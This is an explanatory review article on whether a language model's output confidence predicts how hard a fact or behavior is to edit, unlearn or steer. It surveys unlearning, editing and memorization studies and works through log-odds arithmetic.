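# Does output confidence predict how hard a model behavior is to edit or unlearn?

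## Confidence, difficulty and the ways to change a model

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Asked for the capital of France, a model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.999. Asked who wrote an obscure novel, the same model may give its best guess 0.4 and spread the rest over other names. Developers sometimes want to change an answer because it is out of date, private or dangerous, and they have several techniques for doing so. Researchers don't yet know whether an answer's probability predicts how hard it is to overwrite or erase, for example whether "Paris" at 0.999 takes more work to change than the novelist at 0.4.

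The pair also shows why the question is hard to test. "Paris" is correct, short, and often appears next to "France" in the training text. Any of these could make it hard to change, whatever probability the model gives it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tried to erase capitals and book authors from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the pairs most common in its training text were the hardest to remove. They did not measure the model's confidence.

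### Reading confidence from the output

At each step the last layer of the model produces one raw score, a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which normally equals 1. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely token. Output confidence is the probability of the model's answer under this distribution.

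Raw probability makes confident answers look more alike than they are. An increase from 0.9 to 0.999 is small, but it cuts the probability left for all other answers from one in ten to one in a thousand. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, make these differences easier to see. The last column of the table shows what happens to each answer if an intervention lowers its log-odds by 3.

| Output confidence | Log-odds | Confidence after a drop of 3 |
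|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.98 |

The same shift in log-odds can overturn an answer with a probability of 0.9 and barely change one at 0.999. This arithmetic doesn't show how real interventions behave, because they may shift some answers more than others. But log-odds do seem to be the natural scale for activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) moved a model toward a persona using both steering and examples in the prompt. The two effects added up in log-odds, and a formula based on that sum predicted the model's behavior in held-out cases with a correlation of 0.98.

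The margin is the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of the runner-up. Because both share the softmax denominator, at $T = 1$ it equals the gap between their logits. For "Paris" at 0.999, the margin is at least 6.9. For the novelist, it depends on how the other 0.6 is divided. If one alternative name has probability 0.38, the margin is 0.05 and a slight disturbance will flip the answer. If no alternative has more than 0.01, the margin is at least 3.7. The log-odds are −0.4 in both cases. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer, instead of the model's answer, minus that of the strongest alternative, so a negative value means the model has the fact wrong. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) subtracts the probabilities themselves, which leaves confident answers close together. With only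 one alternative, answers at 0.99 and 0.999 have margins of 0.98 and 0.998.

Confidence scores also depend on the set of options a study normalizes over. Some studies use the whole vocabulary and others use a short list of answers. *CaseEdit* (2025), a study of commonsense edits in small models, uses five answer letters, and *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* also uses a fixed set of answers. If a novelist's name has a probability of 0.4 over the whole vocabulary and three other names have 0.02 each, normalizing over just those four names raises the novelist's probability to 0.87.

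Most answers run to several tokens, and confidence varies along them. Once a model has written "Gabriel García", the token "Márquez" is almost certain to follow, because the first token largely determined the rest. If a five-token name has one token at 0.4 and four at 0.999, the probability of the whole name is 0.40, the geometric mean of its tokens is 0.83 and the minimum is 0.4. *Functional Entropy* (2026) lists the geometric mean and the minimum among the standard confidence scores, along with the average gap between the top two tokens. The geometric mean is popular because the plain product favors short answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes this problem but calls the remedy ad hoc. For long passages, the tokens with the lowest confidence matter most. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) reports that recalling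 a 600-token story without error requires a sufficient margin at every position.

A model's measured confidence in an answer can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, the mean probability score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The answers' ranking by confidence also changed, so no rescaling of the scores can correct the mismatch. A study that measures confidence under one prompt and tests its edit under another may therefore rank its facts wrongly.

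### Accuracy, stated confidence and training frequency

Models can give false answers with high output confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 22,267 factual questions of five base models, which had only learned to predict text, and of the assistant versions that developers made by training them further. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more, while the assistant versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. For 68.4 percent of these errors, repeated sampling reproduced the same false name. If something makes confident answers hard to change, a test that uses only true facts would miss a good part of it.

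Confidence is also not a stand-in for how often a fact occurred in training. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues found were concentrated on little-known subjects, those with between ten and ten thousand monthly Wikipedia views. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) shows that on multiple-choice questions, confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 whether models picked obscure or famous names, while accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Page views and fame are only rough proxies for training frequency, but these results are enough to show that one cannot infer frequency from output confidence.

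Stated confidence, the figure or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, is a third quantity, and experiments on it are weak evidence about output confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that six measures of the answer's log-probability together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer, rate their confidence, and later choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Output probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one was 0.62 to 0.80 for output probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68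 for ratings.

### Four kinds of intervention

Knowledge editing changes a model so that it replaces an old answer with a chosen new one, such as giving "Lyon" instead of "Paris" as the capital of France. A good edit still works when the question is rephrased, and it doesn't change answers about other facts, such as the capital of Spain.

Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge or abilities while keeping the rest. The examples to remove form the forget set, and those to preserve form the retain set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", distinguishes methods that lower the probability of the old output, scramble the internal representation, train the model to refuse, or overwrite the answer with another one, which is the same as editing.

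Steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. Researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations while it runs, and set its strength with a multiplier. The old behavior returns when they remove the vector.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples. It can be used to edit a model or make it unlearn something, but it also changes answers that nobody meant to change. In one experiment, Su and Zhang trained models on 256 false statements about some subjects and tested the effect on 64 true facts about others. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers deliberately implant a belief by training a model on many generated documents written as if it were true.

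### Measures of difficulty

The obvious measure is whether the edit finally succeeds, but that depends heavily on how success is defined. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) applies two common rules. On zsRE, a question set, the new answer must become the most probable output. On CounterFact, a collection of false rewrites of true facts, it only has to become more probable than the old answer. An edit that cuts "Paris" from 0.999 to 0.02 and raises "Lyon" to 0.03, while some third word becomes most probable, would pass the second rule but fail the first. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) is stricter. It requires the model to write the new answer within 50 tokens and never mention the old one, because some edited models start with the new answer and then revert.

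The same problem arises in unlearning, where two tests of the same fact can disagree about how much of it was erased. Krishnan and colleagues asked their models for the erased fact and, separately, had them judge a question-and-answer pair true or false. For common facts, the true-or-false measure stayed at 99 percent or higher even where the direct answers deteriorated.

A second measure is the amount of intervention, which can be the number of training steps, the size of the change to the weights, or the strength of a steering vector. Unlike final success, it distinguishes an edit that works after five steps from one that works after fifty. Some researchers try to estimate the amount in advance. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) disturbs the weights slightly and treats an example as hard to unlearn if its probability hardly changes. But measuring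 the change in raw probability makes confident answers look hard to unlearn because of the scale alone, since a drop of 1 in log-odds takes 0.4 down to 0.20 but 0.999 only to 0.997. The effects of small disturbances also may not predict the effects of large ones. Su and Zhang could predict the effect of small weight changes almost perfectly, but when they used this method to make five predictions about forgetting, all five failed. In one small model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the method.

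Unlearning success should be reported with collateral damage, since a crude enough method can erase any fact by wrecking the model. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report both in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*. They used features of the model's internal pathways to select examples expected to be hard to unlearn, then ran the same methods with the same settings on these and on a standard forget set. Average unlearning success was 57.8 on their 100-point scale for the standard set and 43.7 for the hard examples. Performance on the retain set was also lower for the hard examples (64.3, against 66.7), as was general knowledge (73.1, against 75.5). These lower scores on all three measures are stronger evidence of difficulty than a drop in success alone.

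The last measure is how quickly the altered model regains the old knowledge when researchers train it a little further. This is called a relearning test, or a relearning attack when an adversary does it. If a fact disappears easily but returns after a few training steps, the change only hid it, and actually removing it may be hard.

### The two goals of unlearning

Success in unlearning also depends on the goal. One goal is to make the model statistically indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the training data minus the forget set. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this. The other goal is to make the model unable to answer at all, whatever a retrained model would do. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between removing the influence of data and suppressing outputs, and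 points out that the first does not guarantee the second. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him.

The two goals differ sharply for the Paris example in the opening pair. A model retrained without a thousand of the pages that name Paris as the capital of France would still learn the fact from the countless pages that remain. Under the first goal, the right result is therefore to leave "Paris" near 0.999, which requires no change to the model. Under the second, the same fact may need a larger change than any other. The novelist's name may appear on only a handful of pages, and a model retrained without them would be guessing, so the two goals are nearly the same for that fact. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make the general point that a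 retrained model may still get forgotten examples right because it generalizes from similar ones. They call the narrow task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behavior that the examples represent.

Claims that confident facts are hard to unlearn nearly always concern the second goal. Efforts to remove dangerous capabilities do too, and they fail if the model can still answer, even if retraining would have given the same result.

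### What a fair test needs

Confidence has to be measured before the intervention, because a probability taken afterward partly measures the outcome, and using it as a predictor is circular. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a related problem with a design that could be used here. They recorded each model's confidence in a separate first round, before giving it the option to abstain, and entered question difficulty as its own variable. *LMEnt* (2025) also uses a predictor from before the change. It found that facts whose answers had flipped between right and wrong during training were easier to override with new information in the prompt. That is suggestive, but flipping is not output confidence, and information in a prompt does not change the weights.

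The outcome should be measured on a scale, not just as success or failure. If an editing method succeeds on 99 facts in 100, a yes-or-no score leaves almost no variation for confidence to predict, but the number of steps or the final margin may still vary widely. Su and Zhang repeated most of their fine-tuning runs 32 times with the training examples in different orders, which let them measure how often the model forgot each fact.

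The hardest requirement is to hold training frequency and the editing or unlearning method fixed. Models tend to be more confident about frequent facts, and those facts also tend to be well connected to other knowledge, so a raw correlation between confidence and difficulty could come entirely from frequency. A test should compare facts with similar training counts but different confidence, in one model, using one method with the same settings. Few developers publish the training data needed to get those counts. Cheng and colleagues held the method fixed but sorted their examples by internal pathways rather than confidence. Krishnan and colleagues had training counts but no confidence measurements.

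Researchers hold three views of what such a test would find. The first is that high confidence marks knowledge that training has reinforced many times, so confident answers take more intervention to change and change less completely. The second is that difficulty depends on where and how the model stores a fact and what else is stored there, so equally confident answers can differ greatly in difficulty. The third is that the training objective creates the link between confidence and difficulty, because the loss function determines how large an update a confident answer produces at each step, and a different loss can weaken or reverse the link.

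## The view that strongly held knowledge resists change

Each time a training text states a fact, training raises the probability of the words that express it. If "Paris" appears next to "France" millions of times, in many different wordings, the model gets millions of small updates toward that answer. People who hold this view argue that these updates leave the model with something like a strong belief, which a short course of editing or unlearning can't easily undo. The standard training loss gives the argument some support, because it equals −log p for the correct next token and stays above zero for any probability below 1. Training therefore keeps raising an answer's probability even after the model has it right.

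The argument is that repetition makes a model more confident in an answer, and that this confidence makes the answer harder to change. Researchers have mostly measured repetition and the difficulty of changing the answer, and have inferred that confidence links the two. Krishnan and colleagues, whose experiments are the main support for this view, made the inference explicitly when they predicted that frequent facts would be harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger.

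### Unlearning invented biographies

To control frequency exactly, Krishnan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on fictional people. They generated 10,000 biographies with random birthdays, birth cities, universities, majors, employers and workplaces, and wrote 60,000 questions and answers about them. They repeated the biographies of one sixth of the people ten times and left those of another sixth at the normal rate. They then trained four models of the GPT-2 design, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on all the biographies but on questions about only half the people. That half included neither of the two test groups, so the models had to answer questions about those groups using what they had read in the biographies.

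By the end of training, the models scored close to 99 percent when completing biographies. They learned to answer questions about the repeated group sooner, but eventually scored about 80 percent on questions about either group.

Krishnan and colleagues used a forget set that contained only questions and answers about one group, such as which company a person worked for. They compared three training losses. Gradient ascent and SimNPO are suppression objectives, which make the old answer less likely. Gradient ascent does this by reversing ordinary training, while SimNPO pushes less as the answer's probability falls. Refusal training, a replacement objective, teaches the model to reply "I don't know". After unlearning, the researchers asked the questions again and also had the model complete sentences from the biographies. Since the forget set contained no biographies, the second test could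 show whether the model had lost the fact or only stopped giving it in reply to a question.

With gradient ascent on the 20-million-parameter model, question scores for employers fell below 20 percent in both groups, but the repeated group kept about 20 points more on biography completion. The pattern recurred for other attributes, larger models and SimNPO. Unlearning also damaged question answering in general. Scores for people outside the forget set fell by 25 percent on questions but by only 10 percent on biographies. The gap between the two tests widened in larger models, which lost the answers to questions but kept more of the biography knowledge.

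Refusal training was the exception, with biography completion never falling below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models memorized "I don't know" as a stock reply, because the phrase had never occurred in their training text. The training left the underlying facts almost intact, and with both groups near the maximum score, a frequency effect could not have shown up. The result is therefore poor evidence that a replacement objective removes the effect.

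### Real facts in OLMo-7B

The second experiment used OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often each subject and its answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that text. "France" and "Paris" did so 18.4 million times, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. They sorted capitals, book authors and the mixed questions of zsRE into three groups by this count, then unlearned facts from either the most common or the rarest group and used the middle group as the retain set. The median count in the common group was about 170 times that in the rare group for books, 360 times for capitals and 820 times for zsRE.

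When runs lost similar amounts of general ability, the model still forgot rare facts more completely than common ones, so greater overall damage can't explain the difference. The frequency effect also appeared under refusal training, so the exception seen in the small models did not recur. The results for books were less consistent, and Krishnan and colleagues report the effect in written answers for gradient ascent and in true-or-false judgments for refusal training.

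Real facts are harder than invented ones to match on everything except frequency. China and Aruba differ in much more than how often the training text mentions their capitals, and a count of passages that mention a country near its capital includes some that never state that the city is the capital. The invented biographies are therefore cleaner evidence that frequency matters, while the OLMo results show that the effect also occurs in models that aren't tiny.

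OLMo could still score near-perfectly on true-or-false tests of common facts after its written answers had deteriorated. For the written test, the model generated answers to rephrased questions. For the true-or-false test, it saw ten examples of answers marked true or false, followed by the fact in question, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the words "True" and "False". On tests of general ability, the model likewise became worse at answering questions without examples, but its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks based on probabilities did not decline.

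A true-or-false judgment is an easier task, because the prompt supplies the answer and the model only has to recognize it. It also doesn't measure output confidence, even though it uses probabilities. If unlearning cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.999 to 0.01, the model will rarely write "Paris", but it may still assign nearly all the probability to "True" when a prompt proposes that answer. The test shows that some knowledge of the answer survived, but not how probable the answer was before unlearning or how probable it is now.

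### Does frequency stand in for confidence?

The two groups of biographies had nearly equal accuracy before unlearning, but the repeated facts were harder to remove. The similar accuracy does not show that the models were equally confident about both groups, because accuracy counts an answer as right whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.9999. A drop of 5 in log-odds would lower the first probability to 0.40 but the second only to 0.985. A difference in confidence that accuracy does not measure could therefore be enough to produce the difference in difficulty that Krishnan and colleagues observed.

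It is unknown whether that happened, because the Rouge-L scores they report for the biographies measure only how much of the generated text overlaps with the reference answer.

Another explanation fits equally well. The researchers repeated each biography by drawing new sentence templates for the same facts, so the repeated group had more variety in wording as well as more exposures. A model trained on "worked at Microsoft", "built a career at Microsoft" and "gained experience at Microsoft" may have more routes to the fact than one trained on a single version many times. Training on questions could then block one route and leave the others open, regardless of the model's confidence. The next view, on how knowledge is stored, would predict the same result.

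The existing setup could separate these explanations, because all the facts within a group have had the same number of exposures. If an attribute's log-odds before unlearning don't predict whether it survives within a group, repetition matters for some reason other than confidence.

### Popular knowledge in later unlearning studies

Work since 2025 mostly agrees that well-established knowledge is harder to remove, though it rarely isolates the effect of frequency. *PULSE* (2025) compared knowledge from original training with knowledge from later fine-tuning in a model that handles both images and text. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set for both, but removing fine-tuned knowledge reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10 percent, while removing knowledge from the original training reduced it by over 90 percent. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise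 found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly under unlearning. Benchmarks that insert invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look easier than it is. The findings are weaker support for the confidence view, because facts added by fine-tuning are usually recent and isolated from the rest of what a model knows, as well as less often repeated.

Frequency also affects collateral damage in models that write code. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) used unlearning to remove sensitive strings from a code model and found that the number of duplicates in the training data significantly affected how well the model programmed afterward. Results were better for secret keys than for email and IP addresses, and the paper gives rare duplication as a possible reason.

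Popularity can affect how unlearning fails as well as how badly. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested the unlearning of people and other entities from technology, sports and entertainment, using a suppression objective related to SimNPO. When asked indirect questions, models reconstructed the names of popular entities in their reasoning more than 74 percent of the time. They never did so for obscure entities, but their accuracy on indirect questions about these entities still ranged from 60 to 90 percent. Obscure entities therefore look easy to erase if the test only checks for the forbidden name, but much of this apparent advantage disappears when the test measures accuracy.

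The clearest challenge to this view comes from Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*. They scored each prompt by how many entities it names and how close those entities are to central figures in a network linking entities that are mentioned together. One network covered the Harry Potter books and the other US senators. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. A method that trains the model to continue the forgotten text with generic words weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at between −0.14 and −0.25.

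Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. Well-connected facts rely on parameters that many other facts in the forget set also use, so each step of gradient ascent damages those parameters again. If they are right, the connections that help a model recall a fact can also make that fact easy to remove, and popular knowledge isn't always the hardest to unlearn.

Their follow-up experiment is less convincing. They rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact. After gradient ascent, raising the score cut recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering it increased recall from 0.37 to 0.62. Both changes fit the reversal, but the starting values do not, because the original high-scoring prompts had more recall than the low-scoring ones. The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, so the experiment shows that some prompts retrieve a fact better than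 others, not that the fact itself was easier to erase. It contradicts the broad claim that entrenched knowledge always resists change, but leaves the narrower claim about confidence open because it measured neither training frequency nor output confidence.

### Overriding an answer from the prompt

Studies that supply new information in the prompt come closer to a direct test, because some of them first record the probability the model assigns to its old answer. But they change what a model says without changing its weights, and the most direct of them used models from 2024 or earlier.

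Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. They recorded each model's answer and its average token log-probability, then asked again with a document that sometimes contained an altered answer. The more probable the original answer, the less often the model adopted the document's version. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject, and was shallow for news and steeper for dates. At −0.45, a rise of 10 percentage points in the original answer's probability corresponds to a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of adoption.

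This is evidence for the view because it uses output confidence measured in advance, but the effect is modest. The fitted lines fall by 10 to 45 points as confidence rises from 0 to 1. The scale may partly explain the modest effect, since Wu and colleagues grouped raw probabilities into ten equal bins and put every answer above 0.9 in the same one.

Wu and colleagues plotted the slope for three models. The table gives the average probability of each model's original answers, along with its responses when the original answer was right and the document was wrong.

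| Model | Average probability of original answer | Adopted the document's answer | Kept its own answer | Gave some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.675 | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.573 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3 | 0.732 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

Llama 3 had the highest average probability and adopted the wrong document's answer least often, as the confidence view would predict. But it also kept its own correct answer least often, because it gave a third answer in more than a quarter of cases. A low adoption rate is therefore not the same as resistance. The slopes have the same weakness, because they measure how often models adopted the document's answer, not how often they kept their own.

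Instructions also affect how readily a model follows a document. Compared with telling GPT-4 to rely strictly on the document, when Wu and colleagues told it to use its own judgment, it followed the document less often, and this rate fell more steeply as its confidence rose. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as one placing Paris in England, with an instruction either to follow it or to ignore it. After fine-tuning on this task, models from three families gave the right answer under both instructions 85 to 95 percent of the time. The researchers found a single direction in the activations of one layer that controlled whether the model used the statement or its own knowledge. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the fine-tuning.

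A model that can give either the old or the new answer to the same question on request has not lost the old one. Its choice depends partly on a general setting for how much weight it gives the prompt, and this setting can matter more than how strongly it holds any particular fact. An unlearning method that aims to make the old answer unavailable under every instruction cannot rely on this setting.

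### "Stubborn knowledge"

The phrase "stubborn knowledge" comes from Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, they studied edits that fail when the new fact is given in the prompt. They attribute such failures to excessive confidence that the model gained in training, but their working definition also covers cases where the model has too little confidence in the new answer.

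In their best-known example, Bi and colleagues tell Llama 2 that the official language of France is English, then ask for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a French priest. The model still answers "French", but by a small margin. The logit for "French" is 0.516 higher than that for "English", which makes it about 1.7 times as likely. The paper gives the logits before and after this edit and three others. Subtracting them shows how much the new answer's logit had to rise in each case.

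| Old answer → new answer | Old answer's lead before | Rise in new answer's logit | Old answer's lead after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Italian | 9.8 | 9.7 | −0.3 | Succeeded |
| United States → Bulgaria | 11.1 | 12.9 | −6.3 | Succeeded |
| Europe → Australia | 13.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Failed |
| French → English | 7.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 | Failed |

"French" had the smallest lead of the four before the edit, and both successful edits overcame larger leads. In the two failed edits, the new answer's logit rose less than half as much as in either success. Four examples are too few to settle the matter, but the case most often used to illustrate overconfidence in an old answer looks more like a failure to raise the new one enough.

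A larger comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Bi and colleagues collected the facts that IKE, an in-context editing method, failed to change more than a third of the time. IKE naturally did worse on these difficult facts, with 56.4 percent accuracy on the smaller Llama 2 model, compared with 85.4 percent on the full set. They also tested ROME, which edits facts by rewriting weights in a chosen layer. ROME's accuracy was 17.7 percent on the difficult facts and 18.2 percent on the full set. With the larger Llama 2 model, it was 42.5 percent on the difficult facts and 39.4 percent on the full set. If excessive confidence in the old answer blocked all kinds of change, ROME should also have done worse on the difficult facts, but it did about equally poorly on both sets.

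The paper contains some evidence that the old answer interferes with the new one. Its method subtracts a fraction of the model's original log-probabilities from those produced with the new fact in the prompt, which penalizes answers the model originally preferred. With the smaller model, subtraction alone raised accuracy on the full set from 85.4 to 89.1 percent. Also boosting words related to the new fact raised it to 91.3 percent.

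### Answers that fluctuated during training

*LMEnt* is a set of models trained on Wikipedia with every mention of a person, place or thing labeled. It includes a record of what each model had read, which the 2024 studies lacked. The researchers gave its largest model, which has 1 billion parameters, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted an override as successful if the model continued with "Rome". Overrides failed more often when the subject and the original answer had appeared together in at least 100 training steps than when they had in ten or fewer.

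The researchers had saved the model at intervals during training, so they could also see when the resistance developed. At the first checkpoint, overrides succeeded 58 to 78 percent of the time. After roughly one pass through the training text, strongly associated facts had become resistant to overrides. Weakly associated facts became harder to override, then easier for a while, then harder again. Overrides also worked less well when the subject and the new answer had often appeared together, which doesn't fit a simple contest of strength, since familiarity might be expected to help the new answer.

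The evidence that fluctuating answers are easier to override comes from six checkpoints in the last two thirds of training. The researchers measured how often answers switched between right and wrong, which they call "prediction brittleness". In a logistic regression predicting successful overrides, its coefficient was 0.54. If each switch counts as one unit, each additional switch multiplies the odds of a successful override by about 1.7.

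Switching is a plausible sign of a small margin, since ordinary training on other text can easily reverse a near-tie. If so, the result would support the confidence view, but the researchers did not measure margins. They also left out every fact whose correctness never changed, which probably excluded the facts the model held most firmly. The regression therefore compares degrees of instability and provides little evidence about the firmly held answers that the view mainly concerns.

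### What editing benchmarks leave out

If strongly held knowledge does resist change, the standard tests of knowledge editing may miss much of the difficulty of editing it. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) found that the two most widely used datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, lean toward obscure subjects. Many of their entries concern subjects with roughly 100 to 1,000 Wikipedia views a month, while ordinary question-answering datasets have more entries on subjects with 10,000 to 100,000.

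Many of the edits also replace answers that the model did not strongly believe. Ma and colleagues compared the perplexity of the old and new answers in a Llama model. Perplexity falls as the average token probability rises. In 16.22 percent of CounterFact cases and 43.31 percent of zsRE cases, the old answer was no more likely than the new one. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 recalled only 57 percent of the CounterFact answers that the edits were supposed to replace.

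The researchers grouped the facts in CounterFact by three measures of popularity: page views, the number of links in a knowledge graph, and the number of short paths between subject and answer. They then edited the facts with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that changes several layers at once. On the exact prompt used for the edit, success declined only slightly for popular facts and remained high. It dropped much further on rephrased prompts. For the most popular facts, ROME fell below its average by about 14 points when popularity was measured by page views, 21 by links and 9 by paths. MEMIT fell by about 11, 13 and 7 points.

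A frequency effect is easy to overlook when edits are tested on the exact prompt, because both methods succeeded there on 99.9 percent of CounterFact edits in the 7-billion-parameter model. On the benchmark's rephrasings, they succeeded on 74.7 and 78.2 percent. Old answers can also return in conversation. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with edited models about 50 successfully changed facts, the edited model reverted to the original answer in 38 percent of the conversations.

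Page views are a rough guide to confidence, and the correlation between popularity and the model's ability to recall a fact was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The perplexity comparison tests the view much more directly, because it measures how much more likely the model found the old answer than the new one before the edit. Ma and colleagues used it to describe the benchmarks, but analyzed editing failures by popularity instead, so it is unclear whether the edits that failed under rephrasing were the ones where this gap was largest.

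## The view that how knowledge is stored matters more than confidence

Very different computations can produce the same output confidence. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.98 because thousands of passages about France support that answer, and give a minor official's name the same probability because it memorized one unusual sentence. People who hold the storage view expect these answers to differ in how hard they are to edit or unlearn, because different components produce them and different knowledge relies on those components. Confidence could still correlate with difficulty, but only to the extent that models store confident answers in similar ways.

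The ideal evidence for this view would be pairs of answers that have equal log-odds but differ in how hard they are to edit or unlearn. The studies that support it measured storage in several ways but did not match their examples on output confidence, so most of them show that storage matters without showing that it matters more than confidence.

### The memorization score

One way to find out what supports an answer is to take away the training example that states it. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure of this kind in 2020, called the memorization score. For a training example $i$, it is

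$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ not in training}]$$

Each probability is an average over many training runs, since random differences between runs produce slightly different models. A score near 0 means that the model would have produced the answer even without that one training example, and a score near 1 means that the answer depends on it.

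The table compares two answers that a model gives with 0.98 confidence. We assume that the model samples its answers from its output distribution, so its chance of being right equals its confidence.

| | Typical answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with the example in training | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Confidence without it | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Memorization score | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Drop in log-odds needed to match a retrained model | 0.4 | 6.3 |

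Matching a retrained model requires almost no change to the typical answer, but a shift about 15 times as large for the atypical one. If the goal is instead to make the model unable to answer, cutting either answer's probability to 0.01 requires a drop of 8.5 in log-odds. The typical answer may then be harder to remove, because everything else that supports it is still in the model.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested how memorization affects unlearning in image classifiers. Calculating memorization scores for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, took roughly 950 times as much computing as retraining the classifier once, which makes the method infeasible for a large language model. They built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, using the images with the lowest scores, the highest scores and the scores nearest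 0.5. They then compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. To measure how closely the two matched, they took the difference in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. They subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1.

Without any unlearning, the model scored 0.988 on the least memorized images, 0.723 on the middle group and 0.231 on the most memorized. Most unlearning methods also scored lower on more memorized images, but the drop was smaller. From the least to the most memorized group, fine-tuning on the retain set alone fell from 0.933 to 0.760, and a method that combines this with gradient ascent on the forget set fell from 0.965 to 0.661. The classifier labeled its training images almost perfectly before unlearning, so the groups differed in how much the correct label depended on memorization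 rather than in accuracy.

Two methods that train the classifier on wrong labels reversed the trend. They scored 0.886 and 0.877 on the most memorized images, but 0.774 and 0.709 on the least memorized. A classifier retrained without the least memorized images still gets most of them right, because it learns the same pattern from other images. Relabeling pushes accuracy on them below that level, which lowers the score.

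Someone who wanted the classifier to fail on those images would count lower accuracy as a success, though a hard one to achieve. When Zhao and colleagues unlearned the three groups one after another on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the combined method never lowered accuracy on the least memorized group. On CIFAR-10, a relabeling method did lower it, but later steps raised it again. This fits the frequency experiments on language models, where well-supported facts were the hardest to erase. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that difficulty depends on both which data one deletes and how one judges success.

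Zhao and colleagues also measured confidence, by averaging the probability the classifier gave the right label in every training epoch (one pass through the data). This average had a rank correlation with memorization of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The images with the lowest averages were the hardest to unlearn, which is the opposite of what the confidence view predicts. But the result again concerns matching a retrained model, and the average mostly reflects how early the classifier learned an image, not its final confidence. Two images that both end training at 0.999 could have averages of 0.9 and 0.5.

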